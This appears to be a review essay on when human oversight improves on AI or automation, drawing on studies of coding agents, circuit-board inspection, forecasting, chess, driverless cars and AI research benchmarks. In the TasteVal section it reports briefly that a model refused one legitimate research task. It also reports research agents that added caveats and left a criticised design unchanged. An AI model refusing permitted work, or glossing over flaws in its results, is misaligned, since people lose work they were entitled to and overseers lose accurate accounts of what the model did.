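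Quality may suffer as well. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking software teams. Individual developers' output kept rising, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. These are trends over time, so AI may not have caused all of the increases. Chen and Stratton's comparison of companies is better evidence that agents create a bottleneck at review, though it doesn't show that rushed reviewers miss more faults.

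### What can automatic tests replace?

Automatic tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what a developer specified. Because they aren't affected by fatigue and can rerun after every change, they are much better than people at checking that old features still work. In the web shop, a test could place an order with a discount code, request a refund and compare the amounts each time the agent edits the calculation.

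But a test covers only what somebody thought to check. The maintainers in METR's study rejected changes that solved the stated problem badly or broke something the tests didn't cover. An agent that misunderstands a request may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its code will then pass. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one specific solution, so they may fail a different solution that works equally well.

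A developer can save time by leaving repetitive work to tests and automated checks and focusing on whether the tests cover the right things. To judge that, she still has to understand the goal and enough of the code's structure to think of cases such as refunds.

### Where do agents do as well alone?

METR's trials tested augmentation, since they compared developers working with and without AI. Far fewer studies compare a supervised coding agent with the same agent working alone. The clearest case for leaving people out is the approval of individual commands, where the automated check did far better than people and human review added almost nothing to it.

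Agents can also finish some whole tasks alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on AI training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. A 46% success rate is useful if a failure is easy to spot and does little harm. If someone has to study each result to learn whether the agent succeeded, the checking uses up much of the time saved.

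People may still review code that AI writes. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week with no human-written code. Google reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers then approve it. Neither figure shows whether the reviewers improved the results.

Agents are improving fastest on work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a November 2026 update in which METR also tested tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. For now, developers can probably contribute more by deciding what is worth building and rejecting bad plans before the agent starts than by watching it carry out a good plan.

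## What does the evidence from factories, warehouses and supply chains show?

Human review should have a better chance of improving on AI in factory inspection than in most of the work described so far, because a worker can check a circuit board in about five seconds by comparing it with a picture of a faultless one. A developer who reviews a change to a program has to work out what else the change might affect.

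### Inspecting circuit boards

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this at a Siemens factory in Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 2024). The 48 workers in the final sample had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each judged the same 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had faults such as a missing component. An AI scored each board from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a fault, but not how accurate the AI was. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the AI suspected a fault.

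The main measure was balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of good boards approved} + \text{share of faulty boards rejected}\right)$$

A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Workers with score | Workers with score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
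| Faulty boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

Workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on five boards, passing two faulty ones and flagging three good ones. On average, workers with only the score corrected about four of those five mistakes but also rejected about 13 correct verdicts. Workers with the heat map corrected nearly all five mistakes, rejected about three correct verdicts, and took no longer over each board.

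The team with the heat map beat the AI alone by 0.7 points, and 73% of its members beat the AI individually. This is some of the best evidence for teams over full automation, because experienced workers were doing a copy of their real job. But the margin is small, and the finding that workers caught the AI's mistakes is based on only five boards. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't strictly show that the team outperformed both workers alone and the AI alone, though workers alone would probably have done worse than the AI.

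The team also missed as many faulty boards as the AI did, about two in 28. Workers caught nearly all the faulty boards that the AI had passed, but they must have approved about as many that it had correctly flagged. The team outperformed the AI only by rejecting fewer good boards, whereas Senoner and colleagues consider a missed fault the more serious mistake. On these figures, the factory would catch almost every fault if it rejected any board that either the worker or the AI flagged, but it would also reject a few more good boards.

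The heat map probably helped because workers could check it, as Fok and Weld's theory of explanations predicts. They could compare the highlighted part with the same part of the faultless board. People recruited online, who had no factory experience, gained almost as much from the heat map as the workers did (6.3 points against 7.7), so the comparison seems to have mattered more than expertise.

Heat maps worked differently in a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% without heat maps to 83.8% with them, slightly above the AI's 82.2%. The gain came from following more of the AI's correct verdicts, as radiologists with heat maps overruled only 50.8% of its mistakes, compared with 57.7% for those without. A heat map can show radiologists where to look, but they have no image of the same patient's lungs free of lesions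 for comparison.

### Rare faults and many products

Faults are much rarer in normal production than in the experiment, as Senoner and colleagues acknowledge. This table gives rough results for three ways of dividing the work if 100 boards in 10,000 are faulty and everyone's error rates stay the same.

| Arrangement | Faulty boards missed | Good boards rejected | Workers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
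| AI alone | 7 | 173 | None |
| Workers with heat maps check every board | 7 | 40 | 13.6 hours |
| Workers with heat maps check only flagged boards | 14 | Fewer than 10 | 22 minutes |

Checking every board takes more than 13 hours and saves about 130 good ones, which is worthwhile only if each board is expensive. Checking only the flagged boards takes far less time, but it doubles the number of missed faults because workers sometimes clear a board that the AI was right to flag. If a faulty board could cause a fire, the factory would do better to scrap every flagged board.

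The error rates might change, since people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. That would be a reason against having people check every board. It would matter less for flagged boards, because about a third of them would be faulty.

Rare faults are also a problem for software that learns from examples. The Siemens system partly avoided this by looking for any deviation from a faultless product, so it didn't need pictures of every possible fault. But dust or a change in the lighting can then look like a fault too. Each new product also requires new training pictures, whereas a worker may need only one picture of what the product should look like.

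*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes the effect of product variety on a working line that makes kitchen hoods, where a robot arm with a camera inspects each hood for defects. The software was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on one variant, the white hood. The system still cut the time for a quality check from 82 seconds to 61. If preparing it for a new variant took 20 hours of work (an invented figure), the factory would have to make about 3,400 of them to recover that time. A factory that makes one product by the million would easily do so, but one that makes a few hundred of each variant may do better with human inspectors.

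Operators on this line looked at the hoods 82% less often than before. The paper counts this as a lower visual workload, which it may well be. But it could also mean that operators know less about the hoods passing through, which matters because the software is wrong about 15% of the time and somebody still has to catch its mistakes.

### Tesla's retreat from automation

Product changes can also make assembly hard to automate. Tesla planned a highly automated factory for its Model 3, with robots doing even the final assembly. According to the trade report *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*, the company assumed this would lower its costs. *Tesla's problem*, an analysis from the business school IMD, says Tesla was aiming for 5,000 cars a week in 2018 but had made fewer than half that many.

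Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed that robots had slowed production. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk Admits That Tesla Relied Too Much on Robots* (2018) quotes an interview in which he said the company had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that didn't work. He called the excessive automation his mistake, and The Guardian's *Elon Musk drafts in humans after robots slow down Tesla Model* (2018) reports that he turned to people to raise production.

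Tesla's experience is weak evidence about human-AI teams. Nobody ran the same line with and without the conveyor belts, and Tesla was introducing a new car at the time, which is difficult for any manufacturer. The belts moved parts and didn't make judgements, so removing them doesn't show that people judge better than machines. Tesla's experience does suggest that automating a process before it works reliably is risky. IMD makes a similar point, arguing that people adapt to change better than machines do.

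Some factories now make products such as smartphones and robot parts with almost nobody on the production floor. They tend to make large numbers of nearly identical items, so engineers can plan each movement once and have machines repeat it. The kitchen-hood system is a smaller example, as it can run its whole sequence of visual, electrical and motor tests without help. Tesla's failure in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of what a stable production line could automate in 2026.

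### Packing boxes

In the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it to minimize wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages, for two kinds of reason.

- **Better information.** The worker can see something the software doesn't know. For example, she might notice that a coat will squash into a smaller box.
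- **Complexity.** The software's plan would work, but the worker can't or won't carry it out exactly. For example, ten odd-shaped items might fit a box only if she packs them in one particular order.

Workers switched to a larger box in about three quarters of these departures, according to slides on the study from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute, and packing took about 50% longer. A worker who tries the small box first has to take everything out and start again.

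Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the software then prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start instead of trying to make workers comply. Alibaba assigned orders at random to the old software or the new. For the packages the model picked out, the new software reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Larger boxes cost more, but Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra box cost, with estimated savings of over $2.6 million a year.

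The time saving is larger than the drop in switching would explain. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, a drop of 5.7 percentage points would save only about 2.5%. Perhaps workers also packed faster when they had more room, even when they could have managed with the small box. The 50% figure is also uncertain, because workers probably switch boxes on packages that would be slow to pack anyway.

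This experiment compares two versions of the software and doesn't test whether packers improve on full automation. It shows that an override can reveal a fault in the machine's plan even when the person has no better information. The software rated a plan as good if the items fitted in theory, and workers' behaviour provided data on which plans were practical.

Companies don't always respond to overrides this way. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter's summary of other reporting, describes managers who bypassed software that set staffing levels for each area. They said it overreacted to brief lulls and didn't account for which workers were suited to physically demanding jobs. Amazon planned to enforce those levels. The managers seem to have had relevant information, but their complaints don't show that their own staffing decisions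 were better.

Automating a manager's decision can work well when the task is simple. Washington University's Olin Blog describes another experiment at Alibaba, in which workers collected items from the shelves 17% to 19% more efficiently when an algorithm assigned their tasks than when a person did. They also thought the algorithm was fairer.

### Overriding an ordering system

Retailers use software to decide what each store should stock, and many let staff change its decisions. Two large field experiments compared this arrangement with full automation and reached opposite results.

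Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*. The retailer's software picked products to remove from particular stores, but merchants, who manage the product range, could overrule it and keep them. The retailer followed the merchants' decisions in most stores and the software's in a random 15%. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it on products with mature or declining sales.

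In the second experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the software's demand forecast. The software then used the new forecast to calculate how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than under full automation.

One plausible explanation for the difference is that merchants in the second experiment changed only the part of the decision they knew about, while in the first their decisions replaced the software's. A merchant may have heard that a garage chain is about to start using a certain part, but she is unlikely to be better than software at weighing the cost of storage against the cost of running out. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differed in their products and in the decisions they covered. Nobody has randomly assigned some merchants to change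 the forecast and others to change the final decision.

Growing products benefited in both experiments, which suggests that private information matters. In the second, merchants' changes cut the average squared forecasting error on growing products from 5.98 to 2.35, while the error on established products stayed at about 2.25. Software that learns from past sales has little data to use when a product is new.

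Private information doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though, because people also add errors of their own. Kesavan and colleagues show this by writing the software's error as *ε* and the merchant's change as *η*. The variance of the new error is

$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \text{Var}(\varepsilon) + \text{Var}(\eta) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The merchant's changes reduce this variance only if

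$$\text{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\eta)$$

Her changes must go against the software's errors often enough to make up for the extra scatter they introduce. Suppose the software is always 10 units too high or 10 too low, and a merchant always changes its forecast by 10. The error disappears if she picks the right direction, but if she picks the wrong one it doubles to 20, and its square quadruples from 100 to 400. She has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. A merchant who is right 70% of the time has useful information but still makes the forecasts worse by this measure.

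The merchants in the experiment passed this test. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

The merchants' changes helped mainly with the products that earned the most. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross margin each earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two thirds of the merchants' total benefit, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. Among products between a fifth and two fifths of the way up from the bottom of the ranking, merchants' changes lowered profit. If merchants had reviewed only the top three tenths, the chain would have gained about 7% more than it did when they reviewed everything, with far less work. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it uses the same data to choose the cut-off and to measure the gain. Merchants may pay more attention to products that earn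 more, which would explain why they did better on them.

### Adjusting demand forecasts

Most companies that forecast demand with software let planners adjust the results. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers later bought. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse.

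*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of this research, reports how often planners at the three manufacturers changed a forecast in the right direction. A large change is one above the median size.

| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner raised the forecast | 55% | 74% |
| Planner lowered the forecast | 63% | 79% |

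When planners raised a forecast slightly, they made it more accurate only slightly more than half the time. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that planners make large changes only when they have a good reason, because managers will notice if those changes go wrong. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show they were doing their job. At one company, forecast meetings took up about 80 hours of managers' time a month.

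A planner who knows about a big order makes a large change because of what she knows, so it doesn't follow that planners in general should make their changes bigger. Doubling an uninformed change would only double the harm. A rule against small changes might also backfire if planners responded by making larger ones.

Planners were also too optimistic. At the manufacturers, lowering a forecast cut the average error from 46.9% to 26.6%, while raising one increased it from 29.1% to 39.6%. The median error fell slightly when planners raised forecasts, so the typical increase helped, but some increases were far too large. Planners may have been influenced by their colleagues' enthusiasm for a coming sales promotion.

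Fildes and Goodwin write that banning planners from raising forecasts would have improved accuracy by over 20 percentage points, instead of the actual 3.6. These figures don't seem comparable, because the 20 points appear to be an average over only the forecasts that planners lowered, whereas the 3.6 covers every forecast they changed. Over all the changed forecasts, a ban would have improved accuracy by about 9 points, still more than twice the actual gain. But it would also have blocked the increases that planners had good reason to make.

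The fourth company, a retailer, shows how easily researchers can misjudge people's overrides. Its planners' increases doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, but the planners were often estimating how much stock would protect a store from running out, so they deliberately aimed higher than the most likely demand. Kesavan and colleagues likewise found that a more accurate forecast need not be more profitable. Still, other managers could mistake the planners' figures for ordinary forecasts, and nobody had worked out how much protection was worth paying for.

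### When is an override worth having?

Overrides in ordering and forecasting helped most where people were likely to know something that wasn't in the data, such as how a new product was catching on. The same was true when suppliers adjusted credit limits for private companies. In inspection, the Siemens workers saw the same boards as the AI, so they contributed a different ability rather than extra information, and the heat map helped them use that ability.

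However, having private information isn't enough. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. The data are broader than those from the four companies in the 2009 study, and they make the case for routine overrides look considerably weaker.

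A company can find out which overrides help by recording the reason for each one and comparing the result with what the software would have done. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Such records would also let a company correct predictable mistakes. Fildes and colleagues found that statistically correcting planners' changes for their usual biases improved the forecasts.

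Good records may eventually make some overrides unnecessary. If planners enter each promotion as data, the software can learn how much promotions usually raise sales, and planners no longer have to guess. They are still useful for events the company has never recorded, such as a fire at a competitor's warehouse.

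## When does full automation do better, and do people keep the skills to help?

Chess players have competed alongside software since 1998. The software roughly matched the best players then and far outplays them now. The results of these human-software teams show what people added at each stage and how long their contribution lasted.

### Chess

Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments were open to people, engines (programs that analyse chess positions), and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that the mixed teams consistently came first, even though engines were already stronger than any person.

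ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) describes the winners of the first tournament, two American amateurs who ran four engines on three computers. Some of the grandmasters who entered had ratings 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins unaided. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both entries of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, had already been eliminated. In *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, the former world champion credited the amateurs' skill at making their computers look deeply into the right positions. The amateurs can't have added much chess knowledge of their own.

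Tournament wins may overstate the teams' advantage. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge about 850 performances by teams and the same number by engines of the same period. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's moves, but their average mistake was slightly larger than the engines'.

By 2014, chess teams of humans and engines had only a small lead over engines playing alone. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of 29 rounds, teams were ahead by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. By a rough calculation, that lead is just short of statistical significance. One private engine on powerful hardware had scored evenly against the teams over 30 games. Teams gained by comparing engines and steering games towards promising positions, but they also lost time and made errors.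 One player missed a winning queen move because he trusted engines that rated the position a draw.

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he won the 32nd world championship. In earlier games he had beaten opponents by finding moves whose benefits came later than engines could calculate. In one of those games, engines recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, and he found a rook move that led to a won one. Engines based on neural networks have since removed most such chances. In the championship he spent 37 moves getting an opponent to advance a pawn, then had to abandon the plan because the next step would have triggered the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

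The next final ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins, all ten because one player had died. Ten people shared the title. Differences between the players no longer decided any game, but nobody entered an engine by itself, so the results don't prove that the players added nothing.

### Could a better chooser have kept the teams ahead?

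Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the partnership with two programs, one trained to play like a strong amateur and one that had learned only by playing itself. When the programs disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between their moves. The table shows the share of points each arrangement scored against a third program when the two partners were about equally strong.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
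| Human-like program alone | 40.0% |
| Engine alone | 35.2% |
| Strong chess engine as manager | 50.1% at best |
| Manager trained to learn which partner does better in which positions | 54.4% |
| Manager that can foresee how the game would continue | 79.9% |

The trained manager never saw the proposed moves, so it did well by using what it had learned about its partners rather than by judging their advice. This fits the amateurs' win in 2005. With a somewhat stronger engine, the managers still improved on the engine alone, but with a much stronger one, only the manager with foresight did. The human-like program could still have helped in a few important positions, but no realistic manager could identify them. The strong engine that scored 50.1% as a manager would have scored 94.2% by playing the moves itself.

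Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, conclude that what people contribute can change as machines improve. In these tournaments, skill at chess came to matter less, and skill at selecting and tuning engines more. But this new role may not last either. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now chooses between chess systems, and that the combination plays better than AlphaZero, one of those systems, plays alone.

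### Driving

With partial automation, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Bainbridge thought people did this kind of monitoring badly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 finding little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person supervising it was looking at a phone.

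Driverless cars remove that job. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published a comparison of the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January of that year, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In its own running total, which had reached 127 million miles by September 2025, Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

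The human baseline came from police reports in the same cities. The researchers left out motorways, where the taxis carried no passengers at the time, and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drove most. They also adjusted for unreported minor injury crashes. The baseline still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The taxis drove too few miles to show much about deaths. US drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over this distance.

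Waymo ran the study on its own cars, but none of these choices could easily explain such a large reduction. This is strong evidence that full automation beats people alone in ordinary city driving. Waymo has tested its cars on public roads with trained specialists supervising from the driver's seat, but the study covers only driverless miles, so it can't show whether a supervisor would make the cars safer.

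Driverless trucks have a much shorter record. Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the manufacturer's request.

Waymo does keep people involved. When a car encounters something confusing, it can send a question to remote staff, such as which lane is open, but the car's software still chooses what to do. A small staff can support many cars as long as the cars don't all need help at once. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people could keep up. If every car sends 12 questions an hour, the company needs 200 people. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could cross dark junctions, but many requested confirmation first, and the backlog left some of them blocking streets.

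### Is AI overtaking people's judgement too?

Choosing which experiment to run next seems to require more judgement than driving does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or AI being tested described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carried it out so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one specialised chip for up to 40 hours.

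At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the researchers compared each AI with the best human attempt:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed for a given score}}{\text{computing time the AI needed for the same score}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

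The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments, so TasteVal doesn't test whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone. The transcripts suggest that a person might help by checking whether an improvement is due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. But a developer could also instruct the model to check every time.

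The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and it probably exaggerates the effect of hiding the method, because the experts used for comparison could see their scores.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study they worked on, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the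 results. The agents did all the engineering, but both of the agents' papers were clear rejections. The agents drew large conclusions from small, artificial datasets, and when an AI reviewer criticised the design, they added caveats instead of changing it.

The graders assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. The agents also used models older than Opus 5.5. The result shows a gap in mid-2026, but only repeated tests over time could show that it is growing.

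Newer tests suggest that the gap hasn't closed. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents, including Opus 5.5, worked on open research problems, and almost none of their papers met every requirement. However, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, so the strict scores partly reflect poor record-keeping. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

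A little human help may greatly improve how well AI agents plan research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked for the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided, though that wasn't necessarily the best choice. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, so a scientist who can supply such a hint is still useful.

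TasteVal and the chasm argument are compatible. AI now seems better than experts at choosing experiments once someone has set the question and a way to score the answer, but people still seem better at deciding what to ask and whether the answer is good enough. In chess, the human role also shifted to higher-level decisions before it shrank again, and nobody knows how long people will keep that role in research.

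### Do people lose the skills they need?

A person can correct a machine only if she can still do enough of the task to recognise a mistake. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

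The study was observational, and critics have pointed to other explanations. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired in the second. Patients in the second period weren't randomly assigned to AI, so those examined without it may have been less likely to have adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Trials show that such software raises detection, so something besides doctors' unaided skill had probably changed. The result is a good reason for a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that three months with AI makes experienced doctors worse.

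The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place is stronger, because it comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which a person supervising a coding agent has to do. Developers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

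Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more, while those who handed it the coding scored below 40%. These groups were small, and the developers who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember months later.

### What can practice preserve?

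Airline pilots have flown with automation for decades, so their manual skills have had time to fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these thinking tasks.

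If the same holds elsewhere, practice should concentrate on noticing and deciding. A radiologist could read a random sample of scans without AI and then learn the diagnosis, which would also show the clinic her current unaided accuracy. A developer could diagnose a fault before asking an agent to fix it. This practice takes time, and reduces accuracy somewhat if the AI is better, so it makes sense only for skills somebody will need.

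People can also learn from AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters studied ideas researchers had extracted from AlphaZero that didn't appear in human games. The grandmasters had to work out the positions themselves, unlike a developer who accepts finished code, and their play improved on positions that used those ideas. Four players are too few to generalise from.

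### Reasons to keep people that don't depend on average accuracy

A machine can perform better than people on average and still fail in ways they wouldn't. Every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, so one unusual event can affect a whole fleet at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't all make them at the same time. An organisation might therefore keep people in reserve even where full automation performs better on ordinary days. The reserve is worth keeping only if it has enough people and they stay in practice.

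Accountability is a reason to keep people involved however accurate the software is. A person refused a loan may want somebody to explain the decision and have the power to change it. Accountability was also part of the debate over whether doctors should review AI's diagnoses. It doesn't require a person to check every case, since a lender can answer for its software and provide a person to hear appeals.

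Some decisions also have no agreed right answer against which to judge a machine's accuracy. Software can estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss at each threshold, but it can't determine how many needless recalls are worth accepting to find one more cancer. People affected by the programme can reasonably disagree about that trade-off. They can settle it when they set the threshold, which gives them more influence than overruling individual results.

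Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

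In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight they require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto whoever was supposed to catch them.

Much of the evidence supports Green. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic inserted into their coding sessions, and physicians trained in using AI still did worse when its advice was wrong. So making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. But Green's objection is much weaker against oversight that people can demonstrably do, such as hearing an appeal with new evidence or shutting down a system whose error rate has jumped.

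Green would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would also have a chance to reject the algorithm. An agency could test the oversight by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.
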